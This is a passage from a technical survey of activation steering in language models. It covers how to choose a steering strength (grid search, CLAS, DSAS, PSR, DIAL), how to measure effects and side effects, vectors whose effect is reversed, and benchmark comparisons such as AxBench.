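Setting the strength extremely high is also an easy way to see what a vector contains. At α = 200, the most likely words for the "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter". The most likely words for the "lying" vector included "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual", which suggests a less precise direction.

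### Trait expression rises and then falls

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate talk, deception, double spacing and impersonations of Marie Curie. They applied difference-in-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and used GPT-4.1 to rate each complete response for expression of the trait, coherence and relevance.

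As the steering coefficient increased, trait expression typically rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance declined throughout, approaching zero at the highest coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly formatting ones, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

The fall in trait expression is compatible with the theory, in which the concept's probability never stops rising, because the theory describes the next word and the judge rated whole responses. Text that repeats "joyful" fifty times gives concept words a very high probability, but a reader wouldn't call it a joyful answer. Next-word probabilities can keep improving after the text has broken down, so the engineer has to read or score complete responses at each strength.

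Bas and Novak also tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples predicted better steering, and found a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours. They describe the separation both as a distance between activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it isn't clear which one failed to predict steering. Either way, the result doesn't rule out the check that Braun and colleagues found useful, whether the differences point in the same direction.

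For a "vegan" persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before output quality collapsed. A strength chosen for a vector from a small pilot may therefore be too low for a vector built from the full data set.

### Grid search

The usual way to choose a strength is a grid search:

1. List some coefficients, often spaced by a constant factor.
2. At each one, generate responses to prompts held out from training.
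3. Score the responses for the attribute and for damage.
4. Keep the coefficient with the strongest effect among those that stay within a limit on the damage.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and accepted only those that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a capability test. A list this coarse can miss a good value by a factor of three, so a finer search around the best value is worthwhile. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the model clearly breaks down, for example because a few tokens get nearly all the probability, and searching only below it. For adaptors trained with factor sampling, the range of strengths used in training is a natural place to start.

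Most of the compute goes to generating text. Testing 40 coefficients on ten prompts, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, requires generating up to 409,600 tokens and scoring 400 responses. This search selects a single strength shared by all layers. Trying every combination of five strengths per layer across 32 layers would take about 2 × 10²² runs.

Bisection can save some of the work of finding a suitable strength. To compare methods fairly, *Steer Like the LLM* repeatedly narrows the range of strengths to find the one at which coherence is 80 out of 100. This works because coherence usually falls as strength rises. Bisecting on the trait score is risky because a low score can mean the strength is too low or too high.

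### CLAS: calculating the strength from the activation

A grid search also can't fix the problem that different inputs need different strengths. The method from Hsu and colleagues with a fixed direction and a calculated amount, CLAS (contextual linear activation steering), replaces the search with training. As described earlier, it is an input-dependent rank-1 edit:

h′ = h + (c · h + c₀)v

Hsu and colleagues call c, together with c₀, the sensing vector.

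Each block has its own direction and sensing vector. Training starts with the sensing vectors at zero, so the model is initially unsteered, and then adjusts them to make example completions more likely. Each example needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas a grid search has to generate every response token by token.

The table shows average accuracy on the 11 tasks and the average time to tune the strength for one task. Both methods use the same directions.

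| Model | Accuracy, fixed strength | Accuracy, CLAS | Seconds, grid search | Seconds, CLAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 3,623 | 168 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 10,604 | 218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 3,910 | 195 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 2,130 | 68 |

CLAS was more accurate on all four models, and tuning it took at most about a twentieth of the time. The gain doesn't depend on which kind of probe supplied the direction. For example, with a plain difference in means, accuracy on Qwen rose from 69.0 to 82.2.

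On some tasks, CLAS helps little or not at all, which is not visible in the averages. It did about as well as the fixed strength on sentiment and style, and 0.5 points worse on average at refusing toxic requests. It did much worse in some individual cases. On short personal summaries with Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS scored 68 and the fixed strength 89. On translation with Llama 3.2 1B, CLAS scored 8 and the fixed strength 21.

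Hsu and colleagues also tested CLAS with random directions. On Qwen it scored 72.4, higher than a fixed strength along the proper direction, but on the other three models it scored lower than that baseline. The sensing vector can therefore account for much of CLAS's performance, so a good CLAS score is weak evidence that v represents the attribute.

CLAS can also learn to steer when it shouldn't. After training Llama 3.1 70B to refuse toxic requests, Hsu and colleagues tested it on ordinary exam questions. Accuracy fell by 88 points with CLAS and by 6 with the fixed strength, though the two were almost equally good at refusing toxic requests. This is probably because training rewarded refusals and included no examples of harmless requests to answer normally.

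### DSAS: a gate for when to steer

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add such examples. Their gate, DSAS (dynamically scaled activation steering), mixes the original activation with the steered one:

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h), with g = σ(θ · h + b)

T is any existing edit, and σ turns its input into a number between 0 and 1. A gate value of 0 leaves the activation alone, and 1 applies the edit in full. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the gate for toxicity on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences that steering should leave unchanged.

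With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a classifier can separate the two sets using noise alone. The activations were therefore compressed to five dimensions before training. If the classifier still can't separate the sets, g tends towards 0.5 everywhere and the method becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

In one demonstration, a model was steered away from bananas. Without the gate, steering turned the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest into text about programming code. With the gate, the fairy tale continued normally, even at twice the overall strength.

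The gate can also be trained together with the edit. With LinEAS on Gemma 2 2B, joint training reduced toxic outputs to 0.9%, compared with 2.3% for a separately trained gate. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the same combination increased them from 12.8% to 14.8%, so joint training isn't a safe default.

The gate clearly reduced toxicity in these tests, but Hsu and colleagues found it almost useless in theirs, probably because the tasks differ. Their test prompts all called for steering, so there was little to gain from limiting when steering is applied. In toxicity reduction, most of the text needs no steering.

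### PSR: copying the strength of a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM* derives its steering strengths from prompting. It runs the model on the same response with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. The difference between the activations at a token is the shift that the instruction causes there. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the shifts were large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

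The resulting method, PSR (prompt steering replacement), calculates a strength for each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

The adaptor is a rank-1 bottleneck edit with a coefficient α that the user sets. Training either matches the activations that the prompt produced or makes the prompted response more likely. During training, α is the judge's score for the trait in each response, so that it represents how much of the trait the response should show.

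The table compares PSR with steering at a constant strength. Persona scores measure the trait at a coherence of 80 out of 100, AxBench scores run from 0 to 2, and format scores are percentages of instructions followed. In each row, both methods had the same training objective.

| Test | Constant strength | PSR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personas, one layer, Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Personas, all layers, Llama 3.2 3B | 98.9 | 98.6 |
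| AxBench, one layer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.504 | 0.618 |
| AxBench, one layer, Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| Format instructions, one layer, Gemma 2 2B | 10.7 | 54.9 |
| Format instructions, all layers, Mistral 7B | 69.2 | 61.1 |

Calculated strengths helped most with format instructions at a single layer. For personas, training a constant vector at every layer worked just as well. Based on comparisons of activations, *Steer Like the LLM* suggests that this is because later layers partly redistribute a constant shift, bringing the activations closer to those a prompt would produce.

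### Steering fewer tokens

An engineer can also reduce the total intervention by skipping tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, decided at random whether to steer each token. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear or sadness, they had to steer about 70% of the tokens to keep three quarters of the effect. On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition increased with the proportion of steered tokens.

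Eshraghi and colleagues made this comparison at the strength they had chosen for steering every token, so the result doesn't show that skipping half the tokens is better than steering all of them half as hard. When they searched for the best strength at each proportion of steered tokens, it tended to rise as the proportion fell. A coefficient tuned for steering every token will therefore usually be too weak when only some tokens are steered.

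Zhu and Zhu steered only one or five tokens, beginning with the last token of the prompt. They tested safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. These short edits often had much of the effect of steering the whole response and did less harm to general ability, though steering the whole response was more effective in some cases. An edit at the start could still influence the format of the final answer after a long passage of mathematical reasoning.

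Eshraghi and colleagues got weaker results from steering a block of tokens at the start, but they decided at random, once per text, whether to steer the whole block. At a proportion of 0.5, about half of the texts received no steering, so their result is weak evidence against early steering.

Zhu and Zhu also derived how much stronger a single edit has to be. Suppose an engineer adds λv at several positions, and a later token gives those positions attention weights a_i. Adding βv at position j alone has the same effect on that attention head's output, if the weights don't change, when

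β = λ · Σ_i a_i / a_j

For example, if position j receives 40% of the attention that goes to all the steered positions, a strength of 0.1 at every steered position corresponds to 0.25 at j alone. On OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match of the strengths tested. But the formula only matches one head's output at one step, and matching continuous steering exactly might also reproduce the damage it does, so the engineer still has to choose the final value by testing responses.

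### DIAL: training the levels themselves

The methods so far calculate a suitable strength or reduce unnecessary steering, but they don't ensure that setting α to half its full value gives half the effect. *DIAL* trains for intermediate levels directly, using targets that weaken or strengthen an instruction's influence on the next word.

A single adaptor takes any written instruction and a level α. For Gemma 2 9B, the adaptor has 20.6 million parameters and took about four hours to train on one GPU. During training, the steered model generates the responses itself, and the loss compares its next-token probabilities at each position with the target for the chosen level.

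At each token, the adaptor uses the instruction and the 16 most recently edited activations to choose a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ. The first step of the edit is

h_P = h + max(0, τ − u · h)u

The second step rescales h_P to a length between its own and that of h. For example, with u = (1, 0), h = (3, 4) and τ = 4, the first step gives h_P = (4, 4), which has length 5.66. Restoring the original length of 5 would give (3.54, 3.54). If u · h already exceeds the threshold, the activation is unchanged. The level α changes both the threshold and the final length, and the adaptor learns how much to change them at each token.

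On 100 concepts held out from training, the concept score, which ranges from 0 to 2, rose steadily from 0.20 at level 0.5 to 1.42 at level 2. Writing the desired level into the prompt didn't give fine control. For personas on Gemma, the average score out of 100 rose from 12.0 without an instruction to 76.4 at level 1, but only to 91.4 at level 2.

Level 1 is trained to reproduce the effect of putting the instruction in the prompt, but the adaptor needed level 1.5 to match prompting's concept score of 1.29. The adaptor was also much weaker than prompting on instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a given format. On IFEval, Gemma met all the requirements of 53.8% of the prompts at level 2, compared with 72.8% when the instructions were in the prompt. Using both the adaptor and the prompted instructions raised this to 77.4%. *DIAL* reports that high levels can still make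 responses less coherent.

With the adaptor, the model retained 96% to 99% of its unsteered throughput in the inference program vLLM. Calculating the training target directly, which requires running the model twice for every token, retained only 41% to 86%.

For one or two attributes, an engineer can build a similar control from an ordinary steering vector by measuring its effect at several strengths and choosing settings whose effects are evenly spaced. In the example with "nice" and "wonderful", positive words have a total probability of 25%, 50% and 75% at α = 0.95, 1.79 and 2.53. With real text, the engineer would measure how often the attribute appears in complete responses and keep the strength below the point where that frequency begins to fall. The engineer has to repeat this calibration for every attribute, so a shared adaptor like DIAL's becomes more attractive as the number of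 attributes grows.

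## Measuring the effect on the output and the side effects

Engineers need scores to compare options when they choose an adaptor's rank, layer or strength. Four kinds of score are common, and a bad adaptor can do well on any one of them.

### An attribute classifier with perplexity

The oldest approach scores the generated text twice. A classifier estimates whether the text shows the attribute, and a language model supplies the perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

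perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens))

If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. The probabilities should come from the unsteered model or a separate one, because a steered model assigns high probabilities to the kind of text it tends to produce.

Repetitive text can score well on both the attribute classifier and perplexity. A sentiment classifier may give "wonderful wonderful wonderful" the highest score. After a few repetitions, a language model might assign each further "wonderful" a probability of 0.9, which brings the perplexity down towards 1.1. Unsteered GPT-2 scored about 25 in the detoxification tests, so a perplexity far below the unsteered value is as much a warning sign as one far above it. Neither measure shows whether the text answers the user's request.

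### The change in likelihood of fixed texts

Pres, Ruis and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluations should also consider the model's likelihoods. To test these without generating any text, the engineer takes a response y⁺ with the attribute and a response y without it, and calculates BiPO's Δ, which is the change steering causes in the log-probability of y⁺ minus the change it causes in that of y. This measure needs no judge, gives the same result every time and covers whole responses.

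Δ, the change in the log-probability of y⁺ minus the change in that of y, can rise while both responses become less likely. Suppose steering changes the log-probability of y⁺ from −120 to −130 and that of y from −40 to −90. Then Δ = −10 + 50 = 40, a large apparent success, even though the model has moved probability away from both responses and towards other texts, which may be nonsense. The results should therefore include both changes separately, along with text generated by the steered model.

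### Steerability: a slope against the coefficient

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions. One question of this type, which tests for short-sightedness, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The model's preference is the difference between two logits:

m = logit(answer with the attribute) − logit(answer without it)

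Tan and colleagues calculated the average m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. They call its slope the steerability. If m is −3 at a coefficient of −1, −2 at 0 and −1 at 1, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

The slope can be positive even when the model's most likely answer stays the same. With only two possible answers, raising m from −3 to −1 raises the probability of the short-sighted one from 0.05 to 0.27, so waiting is still the more likely answer in this example at every strength tested.

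The slope also doesn't show the shape of the curve. If m is 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0 at coefficients from 0 to 4, the best-fitting line is flat, although the vector works well at 2. Bas and Novak found this rise and fall for many attributes in complete responses, so the curve is worth plotting. The model's choice between two letters may also not match what it would write, as in the buried-gold example.

### Judged scores and the AxBench protocol

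For open-ended text, a common choice is the protocol from AxBench. Wu and colleagues test each concept as follows:

1. Draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, and split them into two sets of five.
2. At each of 14 strengths, generate a response of up to 128 tokens to each instruction.
3. Have a judge model score each response 0, 1 or 2 for showing the concept (C), for relating to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F).
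4. Combine the three scores by their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of them is 0.
5. Choose the strength with the best average on the first five instructions, and report its average on the other five.

The harmonic mean of 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A plain average would give 1.67 and 1.33, so the second response, which is impossible to read, would score only a third of a point below the first. It would also score higher than a readable response with a score of 1 on everything.

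The engineer has to combine the scores for each response before averaging across responses. Suppose one response scores 2, 0 and 2 because it ignores the instruction, and another scores 0, 2 and 2 because it ignores the concept. Both have a harmonic mean of 0. If the engineer first averages each score across the two responses, the results are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, although both responses failed.

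Even a correct average doesn't show how the scores are distributed. An average of 1 can come from ten mediocre responses that each score 1, or from five perfect ones that score 2 and five failures that score 0. The share of responses that score 0 distinguishes the two cases.

The split into two sets matters because the best score among 14 strengths is partly due to luck. Suppose that all 14 are equally good and that single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.7. An average over five responses then has a standard deviation of 0.31. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 14 averages will be about 0.53 too high. Testing on new instructions removes that bias. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues instead chose one strength per method on the same prompts they reported, and they acknowledge that this may be slightly optimistic. They averaged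 over as many as 500 concepts, so luck had little effect. An engineer working with a single attribute needs the split, preferably with more than five instructions in each set.

The judge is told to base the instruction score only on whether the response is on the same topic as the instruction, and to ignore completeness and relevance when scoring fluency. A fluent, on-topic response that includes the concept can therefore get full marks even if every fact in it is wrong. Because responses are limited to 128 tokens, the scores also don't capture any breakdown later in a long answer.

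People don't agree closely on these scores either. Yang and colleagues cite a check from AxBench in which five people each rated 30 steered responses. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Averaging over many responses reduces random disagreement, but it can't remove a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

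### Inputs that move the wrong way

All four measures are usually reported as averages over inputs, and steering can help on average while having the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Tan and colleagues calculated a separate slope for each question in 40 datasets, most of them about personas and attitudes. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. The models were Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

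The answer format was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the answer with the attribute was equally often A and B, and equally often "Yes" and "No". The vectors still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and which one differed between datasets. Suppose a unit of steering raises m by 3 when the attribute's answer is B and lowers it by 1 when it is A. The vector could be adding 1 for the attribute and shifting m by 2 in favour of the letter B. The average effect is 1, but steering lowers m on half of the questions. Scoring the two answer orders separately reveals this.

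*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* repeated the test on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B. It compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples, and used 250 training and 500 test questions for each. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. No type of prompt was clearly better than the others, even though the resulting vectors could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

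A question counts as moving the wrong way in these percentages even if its preference falls by a trivial amount. A vector with no systematic effect would move about half of the questions each way by chance, so 50% suggests a vector that does nothing useful rather than one that works in reverse. Papers should therefore report the size of the wrong-way shifts as well as their number.

The choice of training examples also adds variation. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples differed widely between random draws, while vectors from 200 or more were almost identical. Yang and colleagues drew five training sets of 24 labelled responses for each concept and measured how much the gain in the AxBench-style score varied between sets. For LoReFT on Gemma 2 2B, the average gain was 0.53 and the typical standard deviation was 0.12. For a RePS vector, the figures were 0.20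 and 0.08. With so little training data, a difference of 0.1 between two adaptors for the same attribute may come entirely from the choice of examples.

### What predicts reliable steering

Steering tended to have a larger effect and move fewer inputs the wrong way when the activation differences pointed in similar directions, which an engineer can check before training. A second predictor was how well the vector separates examples with the attribute from those without it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by the first author of the 2025 paper, tests this by projecting each activation onto the line through the two group means and placing the means at −1 and 1. The separation, d′, is the distance between the means divided by the typical standard deviation within a group.

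If both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and a cut halfway between the means sorts 98% of the examples correctly. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1, and the cut sorts only 69% correctly. Datasets with the larger d′ were easier to steer. The thesis uses the same model and datasets as the paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

How well steering works also depends on the attribute. Tan and colleagues compared the steerability of datasets in two models that differed in size, design and training data, and found a rank correlation of 0.77. An attribute that is hard to steer toward in one model is therefore likely to be hard to steer toward in another.

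Good separation doesn't guarantee good steering, however. In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts about as well as difference-in-means vectors but steered much less well.

### Directions that detect an attribute but steer against it

A direction can separate texts with an attribute from texts without it and still steer the model the wrong way. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions along which texts with an attribute reliably score higher, yet adding the direction makes the model show less of the attribute. As a rough analogy, a thermostat's thermometer reads higher in a warm room, but holding a match to it switches the heating off.

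The experiments mainly used the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, and covered five attributes, including short-sightedness, wealth-seeking and truthfulness. For each head, the researchers computed the difference between the mean output on texts with the attribute and the mean output on texts without it. They kept the vectors that detected the attribute well, usually those with an AUC of at least 0.85, meaning that a random text with the attribute scores above a random text without it at least 85% of the time. They then steered with each vector at more than 40 strengths, positive and negative. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the strength rose.

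A reversed vector has the opposite of the intended effect on average, and it works if the engineer changes its sign. This is a different problem from the wrong-way inputs above, which are individual questions that respond badly to a vector.

For Gemma, Torop and colleagues also tested vectors in the outputs of whole layers. The table shows how many vectors had a strong and steady effect, pooled over the five attributes. The thresholds apply to the change in the multiple-choice score between negative and positive strengths.

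| Where the vector acts | Vectors tested | Reversed, effect of 0.1 or more | Reversed, 0.3 or more | Normal, 0.1 or more | Normal, 0.3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | 529 | 85 | 42 | 95 | 52 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 9 |

Reversed vectors were nearly as common as normal ones among attention heads, but they were rare and weak in layer outputs. That may explain why separation was a useful predictor for Braun and colleagues, who steered the output of a layer.

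Checking every head by generating text is expensive, so Torop and colleagues devised a test that only runs the model on questions:

1. Add the head's vector at several strengths.
2. In each later head that also detects the attribute, record how far the output moves along that head's own attribute direction, relative to its normal variation.
3. Fit the slope of this movement against the strength, and average the slopes over the later heads.

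A negative average means that steering makes the later heads respond as if the attribute were absent. The sign of this average correctly classified 82% of 90 selected vectors, half of them reversed. For one head in Gemma, the test took 74 seconds, while generating the responses for a judge took about an hour. Torop and colleagues treat the slope as a symptom of reversal and don't claim to have found the cause. One possible mechanism is that some heads cancel earlier output, as Elhage and colleagues hint.

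In 27 of 30 tests, flipping the flagged vectors improved an established method that steers many heads at once. When the goal was to make Gemma refuse more often, the original method raised the judge's score only from 2.45 to 2.48, on a scale from 1 to 4, because the flagged heads offset much of the other heads' effect. Leaving out the flagged heads raised the score to 2.73, and flipping them raised it to 3.18.

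The reversal isn't limited to fixed vectors. Torop and colleagues repeated six of the 30 tests with AcT, the affine method that fits a line to each coordinate, promoting and suppressing one attribute in each of the three models. AcT uses separate maps to promote and suppress an attribute, so they swapped the two maps in the flagged heads. For short-sightedness in Qwen, the unsteered score was 1.76. Ordinary AcT raised it to 1.83, and AcT with the swaps raised it to 2.54. For corrigibility (accepting correction) in Olmo, the corresponding scores were 1.56, 2.49 and 2.73. They based the swaps on the test results for fixed vectors, without adjusting them for AcT, which suggests that the reversal comes from the head rather than the form of the edit, although three pairs of model and attribute are a small sample.

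Training an adaptor to make example responses more likely sets its sign according to its effect on the output, so the sign should not end up reversed. The risk of a reversed sign is greatest when an engineer computes a direction from activations and then applies it to attention heads. Generating a few responses at +α and −α is enough to catch the error.

### Testing for side effects

A steered model can show the target attribute and stay fluent but get worse at something else. Yang and colleagues' suite, SteerScope, tests for this with eleven measures. For each concept and steering strength, it compares the steered and unsteered models on the same items.

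| What may change | Test | Concepts | Items per concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance and fluency (two measures) | Judge scores on AlpacaEval responses | 500 | 10 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 500 | 20 |
| Resistance to misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 500 | 20 |
| Social bias, with and without enough context to answer (two measures) | BBQ | 500 | 20 |
| Language understanding | SuperGLUE, eight tasks | 50 | 160 |
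| Mathematics | Easiest level of the MATH set | 50 | 20 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval | 50 | 20 |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | JailbreakBench | 50 | 20 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | JailbreakBench | 50 | 20 |

For each measure, the loss is the drop from the unsteered score divided by the measure's range. If fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its 0-to-2 scale, the loss is 0.2. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven losses. At its chosen strength, A-PSR, the version of PSR that steers every layer, raised the concept score by 1.20 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.30 on Gemma 2 9B, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Stronger steering generally brought larger side effects.

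The composite has the same weakness as the plain average of judge scores. If an adaptor took a model from refusing no harmless requests to refusing all of them, and changed nothing else, the composite would be 1/11, or 0.09, which is lower than A-PSR's. The methods' ranking on refusals of harmless requests also differed most from their rankings on the other measures, so a good composite gives little information about these refusals. Reports need to show the eleven losses separately.

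Yang and colleagues checked whether their main result, that no activation-steering method beat the better prompting baseline on both effect and side effects, depended on weighting the measures equally. They recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. The result held for over 99.8% of the sets when the weights were drawn evenly. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it held for 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. The finding is therefore robust for someone who cares about many abilities, but less so for someone who cares about one or two.

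A model could also pass some of the tests after losing the ability to write coherently. For MMLU, TruthfulQA, BBQ and SuperGLUE, the suite reads the model's answer from the probabilities of the listed options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. For mathematics and IFEval, the model writes up to 1,024 tokens, so these tests are more likely to reveal damaged writing.

### When steering one behaviour changes another

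Side effects can include gains in ability as well as losses. Yang and colleagues found that some methods slightly raised Gemma 2 2B's MMLU accuracy at low strengths. When they reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses. Random disturbance would have had a similar effect in both directions, so the concept itself seems to interact with the ability being tested. Running the unrelated tasks at both +α and −α can distinguish the two explanations with little extra compute.

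This overlap between behaviours is called entanglement, and it matters most for safety. *SteeringSafety*, a 2026 benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, studies it across nine aspects of safety, according to Yang and colleagues. General exams are a poor substitute for such tests. For example, an engineer who steers a model towards agreeableness should check whether it now agrees with false statements.

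Summarisation tests a different kind of side effect, because the steered text must also stay faithful to a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of news summaries. Steering changed all four, but high strengths consistently reduced text quality. Prompting gave weaker control but preserved quality. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best trade-off, so an evaluation should include the combination as well as each method alone.

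### When the prompts change

Users will give an adapted model prompts unlike those in the adaptor's test set. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on such prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system prompt or before the question. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too, although the effect was weaker on average. The rank correlation between results on the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, which is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

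Yang and colleagues instead varied the language, choosing each method's strength on English prompts and then testing 50 concepts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table compares steered Gemma 2 2B with the unsteered model in the same language. The gain in concept score and the loss of relevance are in points on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the gain in the combined score remained outside English.

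| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Combined gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by a model | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 79% |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

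The RePS vector transfers almost perfectly to other languages by concept score alone, but its responses in those languages drifted much further from the question. The share of the gain that remains outside English can also mislead on its own. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with a linear probe kept 123% of its gain, but the gain outside English was only 0.26, compared with 0.98 for the prompt.

### A reporting checklist

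A report on a steering adaptor should include:

- **The whole strength curve.** Show the attribute, relevance and fluency at every strength tested, including zero and at least one negative value. Mark the strength chosen and say which prompts were used to choose it.
- **Unsteered and prompted baselines.** The unsteered model shows how much of the attribute was there already. The prompt should be a serious attempt, since a weak one makes any adaptor look good.
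- **A random-direction control.** Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training examples before computing a difference in means, then gave the resulting vector the same search over strengths as the real ones. On Gemma 2 9B, it gained 0.027 in the combined score on English prompts. Spherical steering, a method that rotates activations towards a concept's direction, gained 0.022, so its small gain is no evidence that it works. The random vector should have the same length as the real one.
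- **The spread across inputs.** Give the share of inputs that moved the wrong way and by how much, and the share of responses with a combined score of 0. If the training set is small, repeat the training on several draws of examples.
- **Unrelated tasks.** Report each one separately, and include at least one that requires long written answers. Add harmless requests that resemble the target but should get a normal reply, as well as prompts in the languages and with the system prompt that the model will have in use.

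## What direct comparisons show

Several papers compare fixed vectors, low-rank adaptors and prompting on the same tasks, and their rankings conflict. A rank-4 LoReFT edit scores a third higher than a trained vector on a small Gemma model, but only about a third as high as the vector on a large one. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how many layers each adaptor edits, where the vector comes from, how many examples there are and how much tuning each method gets.

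### The AxBench ranking

Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in each of four settings: Gemma 2 2B at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31. Each concept is an automatically written description of a sparse autoencoder feature, so that feature can be used to steer toward the concept. The table shows average steering scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average of the four settings |
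| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

Prompting's lead comes from its results on the 9B model. On the 2B model, LoReFT matched it. Wu and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, so its score is a rough estimate.

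Sparse autoencoders scored poorly even though the concepts came from their own features. Many of the automatic feature descriptions concern single tokens, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the low score to poor descriptions. When they instead chose the feature that best detected the concept in the training data, the average score fell slightly, to 0.157. Concept by concept, the difference in means beat the sparse autoencoder 58.7% of the time and ReFT-r1 did so 81.8% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

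The methods weren't compared on equal terms. LoRA and LoReFT edited four layers, while ReFT-r1 and the other vector methods edited one. But the vector methods used the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, while prompting and the fine-tuned models ran at a single setting.

### How ReFT-r1 works

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector w of length 1 both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Each training step goes as follows:

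1. For every token in the text, calculate a detection score, max(0, h · w).
2. Average the k highest scores, and add that multiple of w to every activation.
3. Adjust w to make the response with the concept more likely, with a penalty on the remaining detection scores.

Suppose five tokens have detection scores of 0, 4, 1, 0 and 2, and k is 2. The two highest scores average 3, so the edit adds 3w to all five activations. The penalty falls on the remaining nonzero score, 1, which pushes training toward a w that gives a few tokens high scores and the rest scores near zero.

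At inference, ReFT-r1 skips the detection step and adds the vector αw to every activation, where α is a chosen factor times the highest detection score seen in the evaluation data. This makes it a fixed steering vector, despite the "r1" (rank-1) in its name, so its results provide little evidence about a rank-1 LoReFT edit.

Wu and colleagues took ReFT-r1's success as a sign that learning detection and steering together may be the way forward. Later results weaken that case. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* trained plain vectors on the language-modelling loss alone, and they scored higher than ReFT-r1 in all four settings. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, for example, the plain vector scored 0.788 and ReFT-r1 0.630.

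### The ranking reverses on larger models

The same paper used its preference loss, RePS, to train steering vectors, rank-4 LoRA and rank-4 LoReFT. It also added two Gemma 3 models.

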